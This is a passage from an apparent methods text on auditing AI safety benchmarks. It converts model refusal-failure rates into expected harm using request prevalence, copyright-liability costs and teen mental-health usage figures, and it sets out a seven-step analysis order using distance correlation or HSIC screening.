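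Estimating harm in use requires the prevalence of each type of request as well as a good prediction of failures per test. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with the calculation from the first section, which multiplies failure rate by prevalence. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19% of test prompts for sexual content and 15% of those involving violence or extremism. Requests for sexual content are much more common in real conversations, so the estimated exposures per 100,000 queries are about 1,150 for sexual content and 120 for violence or extremism.

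Within one category, this multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, so it doesn't change correlations or rankings. It matters when an auditor adds categories together or needs to know how much harm to expect.

Their next example estimates what copyright failures might cost a platform with about 1,000 daily users:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million |
| Share that are jailbreak attempts | 1% |
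| Share of those on which GPT-4 Turbo fails | 0.6% |
| Share of failures that lead to liability | 0.2% |
| Typical damages | $31,591 |

The product is roughly $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. They present the estimate as an illustration because several steps are guesses. For example, they had no figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so they used the share for all jailbreaks. They also used the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices to estimate the share of failures that lead to liability, although copyright owners will never learn of most private chatbot conversations.

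The damages figure understates the expected cost because it is an average on a logarithmic scale. Awards within two standard deviations of it range from about $345 to $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000 a year.

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of how models respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They combined its results with estimates of how many teenagers use each service and how common and severe each problem is. For suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, because 59% of the teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude.

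The estimated burden per conversation was about 50% larger for the Claude model. If an auditor correlated benchmark scores with total harm, the result would mostly reflect how popular each model was. Total harm is the right outcome for deciding where to intervene first, and harm per conversation for deciding which model to use. Yu and colleagues make clear that neither figure is a count of actual injuries.

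### An order of work

Distance correlation or HSIC can help an auditor notice a relation that nobody expected, but the analyses above have to establish what that relation is. A sensible order is:

1. **Write down the decision.** Choose the measure of harm, any level of severe harm, and what counts as one case. Name one main analysis from the first table of this section, and set aside some developers' models or wait for later releases.
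2. **Plot hazard against score and count the severe events.** If there are none, report the limit from the rule of three.
3. **Run the main analysis.** Report an estimate with an interval that allows for models from the same developer.
4. **Screen for anything it missed.** Run one distance correlation or HSIC test, chosen in advance, with a permutation p-value. Counting it as a second main test would require a correction for multiple testing.
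5. **If the screen is significant, find out why.** Check the plot for a trend, a hump, a change in spread, clusters of related models or a single extreme point. Then state a specific hypothesis with a direction, such as "models scoring above 80 are more likely to cause more than 50 units of harm".
6. **Test that hypothesis on the new models.** Use the analysis that matches it, and score its predictions against a simple baseline. If they fail, report the screening result as unexplained and don't cite it as validation.
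7. **Convert the confirmed relation into expected harm.** Use current figures for how people use the model, and repeat the calculation when those figures change.

If the screen is not significant, the auditor should report which relations the panel was large enough to detect. With 20 models, distance correlation usually missed even the strong hump in the simulations by Karch and colleagues, so a null result would not justify skipping the main analysis or declaring the benchmark useless.
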